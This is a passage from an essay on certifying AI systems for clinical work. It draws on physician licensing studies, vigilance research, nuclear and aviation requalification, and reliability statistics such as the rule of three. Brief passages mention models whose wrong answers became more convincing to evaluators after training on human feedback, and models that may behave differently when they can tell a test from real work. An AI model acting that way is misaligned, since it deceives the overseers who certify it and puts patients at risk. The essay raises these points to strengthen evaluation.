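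Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the top quarter. After adjustment for sex, specialty, country of training and province, the bottom quarter's rate was still 52% higher. This probably understates the true relationship, because examiners scored communication in only three or four of the 20 cases, so the scores are very noisy. Complaints are also an imperfect record of performance, because patients may never find out about some mistakes, such as a doctor forgetting to check a kidney result.

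Scores for gathering information and solving problems in the same consultations had no relationship to complaints. In the written examination, the best predictor was a set of 36 to 40 clinical problems limited to decisions where doctors tend to make mistakes that can harm patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on these problems had 77% more complaints about quality of care. The same difference in scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions was associated with 29% more complaints, which could have been due to chance. An examiner who tests the renewal system on 500 typical requests is mostly testing easy cases. A test built around scanned letters and patients on eleven medicines would probably predict the system's later performance better.

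The best-known study of deaths concerns the certification examination of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which most US internists take after residency. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 455,120 hospitalisations of Medicare patients treated by 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who care for inpatients. It compares doctors within the same hospital, so a high scorer's results couldn't simply reflect a job at a better hospital. Patients of doctors with exam scores in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%), and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted within seven days. At 30 days, the difference in deaths shrank to 3.5%, and the difference in readmissions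 disappeared.

In the study, 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so an 8% reduction is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalisations. This matters a lot across a health system, but nobody could detect it in one doctor's records, because the average doctor had about 66 of these hospitalisations and two or three of those patients died within the week.

Licensing examinations show a similar pattern. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, analysed 150,907 patients with five common conditions in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals. A score one standard deviation higher on the US licensing examination was associated with 6% lower odds of dying in hospital. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in mortality and those between hospitals for about 12%, so even a perfect test of doctors would leave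 most of the variation unexplained.

Examining bodies produced much of this evidence. Some of Gray's co-authors work for ABIM, and Abulela and colleagues did their study within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls access to the licensing scores. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a blog post about another study of licensing scores and hospital outcomes, complains that its researchers didn't explain how they chose their variables and left out anyone who identified as a hospitalist. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but the link between higher scores and better care is harder to dismiss because it recurs across countries and outcomes. According to ABIM's summary, a 2026 review of 44 studies, covering more than a million physicians, found that better examination performance consistently went with better care. ABIM calls the review independent,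 although some of the reviewers came from the Medical Council of Canada, which runs Canada's examinations.

### What a score leaves open

These studies compare high scores with low ones, but a certificate usually records only that someone passed. Abulela and colleagues also looked at whether each doctor was board certified, and found no statistically significant association with mortality after accounting for the score and other factors.

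These studies also include few people who never passed. In Tamblyn and colleagues' cohort, 230 doctors had failed the practical examination at the first attempt, but only 52 of them never passed it, and they got licences while the requirement was still new. Medical Xpress' *New analysis links resident physicians' exam scores to patient survival* (2024) reports that even the bottom quarter in the hospitalist study had passed. The result therefore supports ranking doctors who pass and makes it plausible that those who fail would do worse, but it doesn't establish how much worse. It also doesn't show where the pass mark should be. Tamblyn and colleagues looked for a communication score below which complaints suddenly became common, but found that complaints rose steadily as scores fell, so a regulator has to decide how much risk to accept.

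None of these studies shows that patients survive because their doctors have the knowledge an examination measures. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) quotes a co-author as saying that this knowledge "directly translates into improved outcomes", but a comparison of high and low scorers can't establish that. Conscientious doctors may both study harder for the examination and reread the chart before they sign a prescription. The score is useful to a regulator of doctors either way, but the ambiguity matters much more for AI systems, because a model can score well without the habits that usually go with a high score in a person.

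Ratings of supervised work aren't obviously a better predictor. During residency, supervisors give trainees "milestone" ratings in areas such as knowledge, patient care and professionalism. Gray and colleagues found no association between these ratings and patients' deaths or readmissions, even for the rating of medical knowledge. But *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) found that doctors with below-target ratings for professionalism and communication were more likely to receive complaints in their first year after training. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings and Surgeons' Early Outcomes* (2024) found that vascular surgeons' ratings may also predict patients' complications after a common operation. According to that study, the ratings in vascular surgery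 are more specific than those in the study that found no association.

This is relevant to the AI "residency" that Bressman and colleagues propose. A supervisor's general impression that the renewal system did well may predict very little. It seems much more promising to count how often the system looked for the kidney result when the protocol required it.

### Competence over a career

Doctors with more experience do not reliably give better care, even though they have seen more patients. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected studies from 1966 to 2004 on how doctors' performance varied with their years in practice. In 32 of 62 evaluations, doctors with more years in practice performed worse on every outcome. In another 13, they performed worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. In only one did they perform better on every outcome.

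The pattern was strongest for knowledge, where all 12 studies found a negative association. One of them surveyed 1,211 doctors about treatments for heart attacks. Those under 40 were more likely to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. The older doctors had apparently kept a practice that was standard when they trained.

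Only seven studies measured patients' health, and their evidence is weaker. In the strongest study, which covered 39,007 heart-attack patients, mortality rose by an estimated 0.5% for each year since the doctor's graduation, but the margin of error just includes no effect. Choudhry and colleagues counted positive and negative results without combining the sizes of the effects, because the studies used such different measures. Most comparisons are between older and younger doctors at one time, so it is hard to distinguish doctors who have declined from doctors who trained in a different era.

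For an AI system, outdated training is a more relevant problem than forgetting, because a fixed model doesn't lose what it learned. Like the doctors who still believed in lidocaine, it can keep applying a standard that has since changed. If a new trial shows that a common drug is dangerous for patients with weak kidneys, last year's certificate doesn't show whether the system will act on that finding.

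### Does recertification help?

US specialty boards stopped issuing lifetime certificates because of concern that doctors' knowledge goes out of date. Before 2000, recertification meant one examination every ten years, according to ABMS (2024), the boards' umbrella body. Since then the boards have required a broader programme called Maintenance of Certification. Many doctors resent it, and the evidence on whether it improves care is mixed.

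The change created a natural experiment, because doctors who had certified before 1990 kept their lifetime certificates. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement and ambulatory care-sensitive hospitalizations* (2014) compared 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to recertify in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who never had to. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 a year among the first group's patients and from 37.0 to 61.4 among the second's. The requirement made no detectable difference in these admissions, though costs grew by $167 less per patient per year in the group that had to recertify.

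A smaller study had a similar result. Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014), in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, compared 105 internists at four hospitals for US veterans on ten measures, such as control of blood pressure and diabetes. Doctors with lifetime certificates did as well as those with expiring ones on all ten. But with so few doctors, the study could have missed fairly large differences on some measures.

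Supporters of recertification cite studies that compare doctors' scores with the care their patients receive and how those patients fare. Since 2022, ABIM has let doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions every three months for five years instead of sitting the ten-year examination. ABIM (2025) reports a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists in which patients had 8% lower seven-day mortality if their doctor scored in the top quarter rather than the bottom quarter. A second study, of 7,089 outpatient internists, found that 28.6% of the top quarter's patients received at least one of 25 low-value services, such as an unnecessary scan, compared with 31% of the bottom quarter's.

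Both results suggest that a test of experienced doctors still measures something useful, but neither shows that requiring the test makes doctors better. The deaths in the hospitalist study also occurred in the two years before the doctors took the test, so the study didn't test whether scores predict later deaths. 2 Minute Medicine's *ABIM research suggests that doctors who maintain board certification provide better patient care* describes a comparison of doctors who kept their certification with doctors who let it lapse. But doctors choose whether to let it lapse, and those who do may differ in many other ways.

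*Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, a 2025 commentary, cites a tally of 33 studies, of which 16 linked the programme to better outcomes, 14 found no link and three found worse outcomes. It adds that the studies were too weak to support firm conclusions. The effects may be small partly because the programme excludes hardly anyone. According to ABIM, 98% to 99% of certificates due for assessment meet the requirement each year. Any benefit would then have to come mostly from what doctors learn while preparing.

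Unlike a human professional, an AI system won't study for a retest, so the benefit has to come from a developer who fixes the problems the retest reveals or a regulator who withdraws the licence. A yearly retest that 99% of systems pass, with no changes afterwards, would accomplish very little.

### Watching for rare events

The most influential experiments on attentiveness began because wartime radar operators were missing signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, once a second, for two hours. Twelve times each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. Mackworth (1948) reported that people missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later one. Anyone paying attention could see a double jump, so the increase in misses reflected a decline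 in attentiveness rather than competence.

Performance didn't decline among people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or among people who were told each time whether they had caught or missed the jump.

Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, go further and argue that perfect vigilance is impossible for people. They cite studies in which trained lifeguards, whatever their experience, became markedly worse within ten minutes at spotting drowning swimmers. They also set out three competing explanations: attention may be a limited resource that use depletes, monotony may make people respond automatically, or people may gradually lose the ability to suppress other thoughts. None fits all the findings. Depletion, for example, doesn't easily explain why a short break restores performance so quickly.

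Their conclusion is plausible for lifeguards and radar operators, but much clinical work is less monotonous because patients talk and each one is different. The closest match to Mackworth's task may be the work of the doctor who spends all afternoon approving the renewal system's answers, when nearly all of them are correct.

Linder and colleagues (2014) examined 21,867 visits for respiratory infections to 204 clinicians in ordinary clinics, who worked in four-hour morning and afternoon sessions. Compared with the first hour, the odds of an antibiotic prescription were almost unchanged in the second hour, 14% higher in the third and 26% higher in the fourth. If 42% of patients got an antibiotic in the first hour, about 48% would get one in the fourth. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions wear clinicians down, and that prescribing is easier than explaining to a patient why a viral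 infection doesn't need antibiotics.

Time pressure would produce the same pattern, since a doctor running late may also take the quicker option. Receptionists might fit in sicker patients at the end of a session, though the researchers adjusted for diagnosis and other patient characteristics. Either way, a patient's treatment seems to have depended partly on the time of the appointment, and no examination of the clinician would have revealed this.

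### Long shifts

Interns, who are doctors in their first year of training, traditionally worked hospital shifts of 24 hours or more. In a randomised trial in two intensive care units in Boston, Landrigan and colleagues (2004) compared this schedule with one that cut the longest shifts and weekly hours. Observers followed the interns around the clock and recorded their errors. Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule, compared with 100 on the shorter one. In a companion study, Lockley and colleagues (2004) recorded eye movements in 20 interns who worked both schedules. The same interns had more than twice as many lapses of attention at night on the traditional schedule, so differences in ability can't explain the result.

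Later and much larger trials found that limiting shift length had little effect on patients. Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) randomised 117 surgical training programmes to keep the limits or waive them. Patients died or had serious complications in 9.0% of cases under the limits and 9.1% without them. Silber and colleagues (2019) ran a similar trial in 63 internal medicine programmes and found that 30-day mortality under flexible schedules was not worse by more than the margin they had set in advance.

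These trials don't really contradict the Boston study. The two schedules they compared were more moderate, both with a limit of 80 hours a week. They also counted deaths and complications, while the Boston observers counted errors, many of which a nurse or pharmacist could catch before they did harm. Shorter shifts also require more handovers, and information can get lost in each one.

In a later trial in six paediatric intensive care units, Landrigan and colleagues (2020) found that residents made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on a schedule without 24-hour shifts, compared with 79 on the traditional schedule. But residents on the shorter shifts also cared for more patients, an average of 8.8 each instead of 6.7, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. Limiting one cause of inattention doesn't help much if the employer makes up for the lost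 hours by increasing the workload.

The trials also give a practical reason to measure more than outcomes. If the renewal clinic tracks only harm to patients, it could miss a high rate of skipped checks as long as a doctor or pharmacist catches the system's errors. It would find out how many checks were being skipped only when that person was away.

### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania to shut down. One of its two working reactors was running, and the other was already down for refuelling. The NRC had learned that control-room staff had been sleeping or otherwise inattentive on duty for at least five months, particularly on the night shift. They included licensed reactor operators, licensed senior operators and shift supervisors. The NRC concluded that managers on the shifts either knew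 and condoned it or should have known.

These operators had met the requirements for one of the most demanding licences in industry. The NRC issued its order because somebody reported that they were sleeping on duty at night, not because it had found them unable to run a reactor. Another examination wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the operators would have stayed awake for it.

No accident occurred at the reactors, so a regulator who looked only at outcomes would also have missed the problem and judged the plant safe. When a reactor runs steadily for months, an inattentive operator and an attentive one can produce the same record until something goes wrong. The same is true of most of the clinic's 20,000 renewals, because a system that never looks at the kidney result will still get the right answer whenever the kidneys are fine.

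The station's owner, Philadelphia Electric, replaced senior managers and retrained the operators, and the reactors stayed shut for about two years. The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and fining individual operators as well. It treated inattentiveness as a failure of the organisation as well as of individuals, which seems right because supervisors were involved.

Twenty years later, a security guard at the same plant filmed colleagues asleep. The NRC had earlier passed a written warning to the plant's new owner, which investigated but couldn't confirm it. By then the industry had much stricter rules about fitness for work, but evidently someone still has to be able to see what happens during the shift and be willing to report it.

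### What nuclear and aviation rules add to a licence

Reactor operators and airline pilots can't simply pass an examination and work until they retire. US federal rules, as they stood in 2025, added requirements of four kinds:

| Requirement | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Requalification | An operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years | For captains, generally a proficiency check every year, with simulator training or another check at six months |
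| Recent practice | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter; otherwise 40 hours under supervision before returning | Three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft within 90 days |
| Duty limits | In general, no more than 16 hours' work in any 24, or 72 in any seven days | Eight or nine hours' flying for a two-pilot crew, depending on the start time, after at least ten hours' rest |
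| Fitness for duty | A medical examination every two years, random drug and alcohol tests, and colleagues trained to notice impairment | A medical examination every 6 or 12 months, depending on age, random drug and alcohol tests, and a declaration of fitness before each flight |

Each requirement addresses something the original examination can't. Requalification identifies knowledge that has faded or gone out of date, and can include emergencies too rare to practise at work. An operator might face a loss of cooling in the simulator every year and never face one at the plant. The recent-practice rules are based on the assumption that skills fade without use. Duty limits and fitness checks concern the person's state on the day, which may have changed since the last test.

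The licences are also narrower than a doctor's. A reactor operator's licence names the facility, and an airline captain needs a separate qualification for each type of airliner. Someone who moves to an unfamiliar plant or aircraft has to train and pass the tests again, even though most of the skills carry over. Bergman and colleagues propose a similarly narrow licence for AI systems.

How much these rules improve safety is hard to measure. Flying is very safe, but aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance have also improved. The rules also depend on regulators being able to see the work. Airliners record the crew's actions and conversation, and two pilots watch each other. At Peach Bottom, people were also supposed to watch each other, but the supervisors who should have reported the problem were part of it.

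### From doctors and pilots to software

Software doesn't tire between tasks. If the renewal system starts each request afresh, with the same instructions and the same model, it handles request 11,306 at four in the morning the same way as request 1. Mackworth's and Linder's results give no reason to expect its performance to decline through the day, so limiting its working hours would be pointless. Any fair comparison with human staff should count this advantage. Experiments still have to settle whether performance declines within one very long task.

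A system that doesn't tire can still be inattentive, though. A tired doctor's lapses fall on whichever patients come late in the session, while a system's lapses may depend on what is in the record. If long scanned letters cause it to skip the kidney check, it may do so for every patient with such a letter, in every clinic that uses it. Rest won't fix this, and a second copy of the system is a poor substitute for a second person because it may skip the same checks.

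Some of the other requirements carry over better. Retesting the system after every update is a reasonable equivalent of requalification, and the tests could include rare emergencies, as simulator sessions do. A fitness check might consist of sending the system a few requests with known answers each morning to confirm that it can still reach the laboratory records. The recent-practice rules are less useful because a model doesn't lose skill when it goes unused, although the clinic may have changed in the meantime.

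The harder problem is that examiners of human candidates rely on abilities they never test. A doctor who passes can almost certainly also read a date, notice that two pages belong to different patients, remember an instruction from a minute ago and ask for help when something looks odd. Examiners leave these abilities out because nearly everyone who can answer the medical questions has them. The score predicts later work partly because people who score well usually have these other abilities too. An AI system could give the same 490 correct answers but lack one of them, and the examination wouldn't reveal it.

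A certifier also cannot simply measure the link between examination scores and work again for AI. Tamblyn and colleagues compared 3,424 doctors, and Gray and colleagues compared 6,898. If a thousand clinics use the same renewal system, their records can show how well that system works, but it has only one examination score, so they cannot show whether higher-scoring systems work better. Finding that out would take records from many different systems doing the same job, and each major update could change the relationship between scores and work.

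## What a passed test can prove about later failure rates

A certifier who has only one system to study must rely mostly on that system's own test results. Suppose the developer of the renewal system fixes the ten errors, and on a retest the system handles all 250 new requests correctly. Its true failure rate could still be higher than most people would expect after a perfect score.

### The rule of three

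Let p be the chance that the system gets a request wrong. If the test requests are independent of one another and come from the same mix as the clinic's queue, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. For 95% confidence, a statistician looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

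Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, as long as the report covers more than 30 patients.

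If a system passes all 250 test cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/250, or 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The clinic handles 20,000 requests a year, so a system with a perfect score could still make 240 wrong renewals a year.

| Clean cases in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong renewals the bound permits in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 240 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 120 |
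| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, which is a year and a half of the clinic's work. If a doctor needed two minutes to check each answer, checking them all would take 1,000 hours.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1.2% or more would get through 250 test cases without a failure at most about once in 20 attempts. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 1.2%, though people often read it that way.

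The rule can also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of handling 30,000 requests without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a true failure rate of about one in 285,000, far below the target. A certifier could allow one failure instead, but the bound then rises to about 4.7/n, so the test would need about 47,000 cases.

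### Aircraft, reactors and cars

Safety engineers faced these limits long before anyone proposed licensing AI. Some critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

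The two NASA researchers also considered ways to shorten the wait, such as tracking how the failure rate falls as engineers fix bugs and then extrapolating. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% between the first fix and the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aviation target, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to show up.

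Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But nobody had shown that the failures were independent, and when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that the only way to establish how often good versions fail together is to measure it directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

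Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice, and reached much the same conclusion. Each kind of evidence runs into limits as the target gets stricter, and combining them often still falls short by several orders of magnitude. They thought the aviation software standard of the time in effect required a very low failure rate, included an admission that nobody could prove it, and allowed a weaker form of certification instead, though some readers called this description a caricature.

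The limit these results imply varies with the system, the evidence and how much testing is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that people cite them for a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, which they never proposed. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

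The renewal system is easier to test than a flight controller, which processes ten or more inputs every second. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can test some slow systems much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year wait drops to 16 days. A developer could probably run 30,000 simulated renewals in about a day.

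Somebody still has to judge the answers, though. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that simulation had made it easier to run many tests, and that the main doubt was now whether the test set-up and the judging could be trusted. If the panel of doctors also overlooks the kidney result on page forty, it will count a wrong renewal as correct. AI systems may make this worse. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on human feedback made some models' wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluated them.

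The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, taking about 400 years.

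The same method works much better for common harms. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so roughly four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches that rate. A test can therefore give good evidence about minor failures but very little about rare, serious ones.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but Waymo drove many of those miles with passengers, so they couldn't have been part of a test before release. The miles also weren't free of deaths. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been to blame, but the human death rate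 counts crashes regardless of fault.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The evidence on injuries is much stronger. By the company's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. Researchers funded by car insurers found an 81% reduction per mile in a smaller sample.

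### Independent trials

All these calculations rest on assumptions that often fail for AI systems. The first is that the trials are independent. Suppose the examiners wrote 50 patient records and made five requests from each. If the system misreads a record, it will probably get all five requests wrong. In the worst case, the 250 requests count as only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% instead of 1.2%.

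Similarly, a developer who runs the same 250 requests on ten copies of the system gets 2,500 answers but very little new evidence, because the copies share one model and will mostly give the same answers. Spreading the test across ten clinics helps more, since each clinic has different patients and records.

A clinic might try to reduce errors by having a second AI model check the first. If the renewal system gets one request in 100 wrong, and the checker misses one error in 100, only one request in 10,000 should go wrong unnoticed. This assumes that the checker is no more likely to miss errors in confusing cases. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that, because even programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same inputs. Two language models that learned from much of the same text might well share more weaknesses. To show that the pair achieves one in 10,000,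 the clinic would need 30,000 test cases with no unnoticed errors, as many as it would need for a single system with that error rate.

A second checker is often still worth having, because it will catch some errors even if it misses many of the same ones as the first. But it is a mistake to certify a combined error rate calculated by multiplying the two checkers' rates, since that assumes their errors are independent.

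### Representative cases

The rule of three also assumes that the test cases and the cases the system handles in deployment come from the same mix. Engineers call a difference between the two distribution shift, and it can be dangerous even when the overall score stays the same.

Suppose a test of 2,000 requests includes 1,900 routine cases and 100 with very long records. The clinic that buys the system has fewer long records, but it has recently taken over a dialysis practice, and the test included no dialysis patients.

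| Type of case | Errors in the test | Errors in a year of use |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 19 of 1,900 (1%) | 194 of 19,400 (1%) |
| Very long record | 21 of 100 (21%) | 84 of 400 (21%) |
| Dialysis patient | None tested | 122 of 200 (61%) |
| All cases | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 400 of 20,000 (2%) |

The system scores 98% both in the test and at work, and it performs exactly as well as before on the two kinds of case it was tested on. But it gets most of the dialysis patients' requests wrong. Its overall score stays the same because the clinic happens to have fewer long records, which offsets the extra errors.

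If examiners know about a subgroup, they can test it separately with fairly few cases. A random sample of the clinic's requests would need about 25,000 cases to include 250 dialysis patients, but the examiners could collect 250 dialysis cases directly and report the result separately. They would have to do this for each important subgroup, and getting the bound down to 1.2% for each of twenty subgroups would take 5,000 cases. They also can't collect cases from a subgroup that nobody has thought of.

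A system that does well on one kind of case often, but not always, does well on similar ones. Konrad and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly. The model in that experiment is several generations old, so the size of the drop isn't a guide to current systems. But the experiment does show that people may not be able to tell from the outside where a model's ability ends.

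The system itself can also change the mix. If patients learn that a certain phrase usually gets a renewal approved, more of them will use it. A test designed before release can't include behaviour that the release causes.

### Updates

When the developer changes the model, the strictest approach is to discard the earlier evidence and restart the count of clean cases. Suppose the clinic handles 20,000 requests in a year without a failure. If the model never changed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 6,700 requests. If the developer replaced the model every month, each version would have handled only about 1,670 requests, and the bound for the current version would be about one in 560.

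Old test results probably still deserve some weight after an update, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, but they shouldn't get full weight, because a single change to the instructions could stop the system from opening scanned letters. The results alone can't determine how much they still apply, so someone who knows what changed has to judge that and then retest whatever the update could have affected.

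*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that the system or its setting usually changes, but defends doing the calculation as if neither did. If a developer's evidence is inadequate even on that assumption, it is certainly inadequate in reality. This seems right, and it makes the rule of three more useful for challenging claims than for supporting them.

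### Tests that shape the system

The developer learns exactly what to fix from the ten errors in the first test. If the system then takes the same 500 questions again and gets them all right, the perfect score is very weak evidence of how it will handle new requests. The system could get that score because the developer fixed the underlying problem, for example by making it read every page of a scanned letter, or because of a fix that only works for the ten patients in the test.

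The same thing happens less obviously when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions, by building many versions and submitting the one that scores best. Suppose 20 versions each get 1.2% of requests wrong, and each is tested on a fresh set of 250 cases. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is nearly two in three, and its certificate would look the same as if the developer had tested only one version.

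Examiners can protect the test by keeping the questions secret, using new ones each time and recording every attempt. That costs money, because doctors have to write and grade new cases for each version. Secrecy also slows improvement, since a developer who gets only a pass or fail can't learn much from it. Even secret questions may not be enough if a model can tell a test from real work and behaves differently in each.

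### What can strengthen the claim

The rule of three uses only the number of clean cases. Defenders of certification can fairly object that certifiers know much more than that about a system. The mailing-list post makes this objection to Kalra and Paddock. It argues that nobody would develop a driverless car without extensive precautions, so the sensible question is how much the test driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

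Bayesian statistics gives a way to estimate later failures from a passed test. The statistician starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using real knowledge in the prior when a test has found no failures, partly because priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting estimates. For the 250 clean renewals, a neutral prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an estimate of about 79 wrong renewals in the next 20,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 40.

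The same paper warns against planning around an upper bound just to be cautious. A clinic that plans for 240 wrong renewals might reject a system that would probably have made fewer mistakes than its own overworked staff. To decide whether to use the system, the clinic needs the whole range of plausible failure rates, not just the highest.

Good prior evidence can greatly lower the upper bound on the failure rate. If a certifier can justify giving earlier results the weight of 2,750 clean cases, the new 250 bring the total to 3,000 and the bound falls to about 0.1%. But that weight can be hard to justify, and the developer has an obvious reason to overstate it. If the earlier results came from last year's model in a different hospital, the certifier still has to judge how much an update or a change of patients matters.

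Formal verification, in which a programmer proves mathematically that software always has a certain property, offers a stronger guarantee about a much smaller claim. Nobody can prove that a language model makes sensible prescribing decisions, partly because nobody can write down exactly what "sensible" means. But the developer could put a small conventional program between the model and the pharmacy, and prove that this program never releases a renewal for a controlled substance, or any renewal without a kidney result from the past year.

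The proof covers every possible request, including ones no examiner thought of. But it holds only if the specification and the data are correct, so it wouldn't help if the kidney result belonged to another patient. Strict rules also block some renewals a doctor would have approved, and those patients have to wait. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody systematically records how often a supposedly proven property turns out to be false.

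Certifiers can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The renewal system's safety case might use test results for routine requests, a proof for the excluded drugs, and a plan for doctors to review the hardest records. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, then uses the mileage data as a check. Because the assumptions are written down, a critic can point to the one that seems wrong.

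A safety case is only as reliable as its argument. In the slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents "are so often wrong". Suppose a safety case concludes that the system fails once in 100,000 requests, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake and the true rate is one in 100. The expected failure rate is then about eleven in 100,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, and more testing of the same kind may hardly reduce it.

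Writing and reviewing a good safety case also takes skilled people a long time. A large car company can do this for each major release, but a small developer that updates its model every month probably can't. If regulators accept a weak case to save time, they may end up with the kind of certification that Littlewood and Strigini criticised in aviation.

Narrowing the scope is often the simplest option. A certificate could cover only statin renewals for adults under 75 whose laboratory results are already in the electronic record. Examiners could then test those cases thoroughly and would be less likely to miss a subgroup that the system handles badly. But the 400 patients with difficult cases would still need a doctor, and the system would save less of the doctor's time than the developer had promised.

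The system also has to recognise when a case is out of scope. If the reason for excluding a patient is in a scanned letter that the system doesn't read, it will handle the patient as an ordinary statin case. A narrow certificate therefore needs a separate test of whether the system refers the right cases to a doctor.

Regulators can also accept a weaker claim at first. Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting a less strict target for early operation and openly treating it as a political decision about acceptable risk. Kalra and Paddock similarly want rules that can change as evidence comes in. The first patients or passengers then bear a risk that nobody has measured well, so it matters who they are and whether they have agreed to it.

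### Why failing and passing are unequal

A failed test can be much more informative than a passed one. Suppose the certifier requires no more than one failure in 10,000 requests. A system that just met this requirement would have only a 2.5% chance of making any mistake in a representative test of 250 cases, so one failure is fairly strong evidence that the system falls short. But a perfect score is very weak evidence that the system meets the requirement, because a system ten times worse would still get one 78% of the time.

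Inferring a low failure rate from a clean test also requires more assumptions than drawing a conclusion from a failure. The certifier needs the cases to be representative, the system to stay the same and the questions to be new. But if the system ignores a plainly relevant kidney result, that shows it can make this mistake, whatever the other cases are like. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that experiments can disprove the assumption that separate versions of a program fail independently, but can't confirm it at the very low failure rates that matter.

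Under the proposal by Konrad and colleagues for authorising AI systems, a regulator may consider a deployment that meets every requirement but doesn't have to approve it. A deployment that fails even one requirement can't go ahead until the developer redesigns it and has it assessed again.

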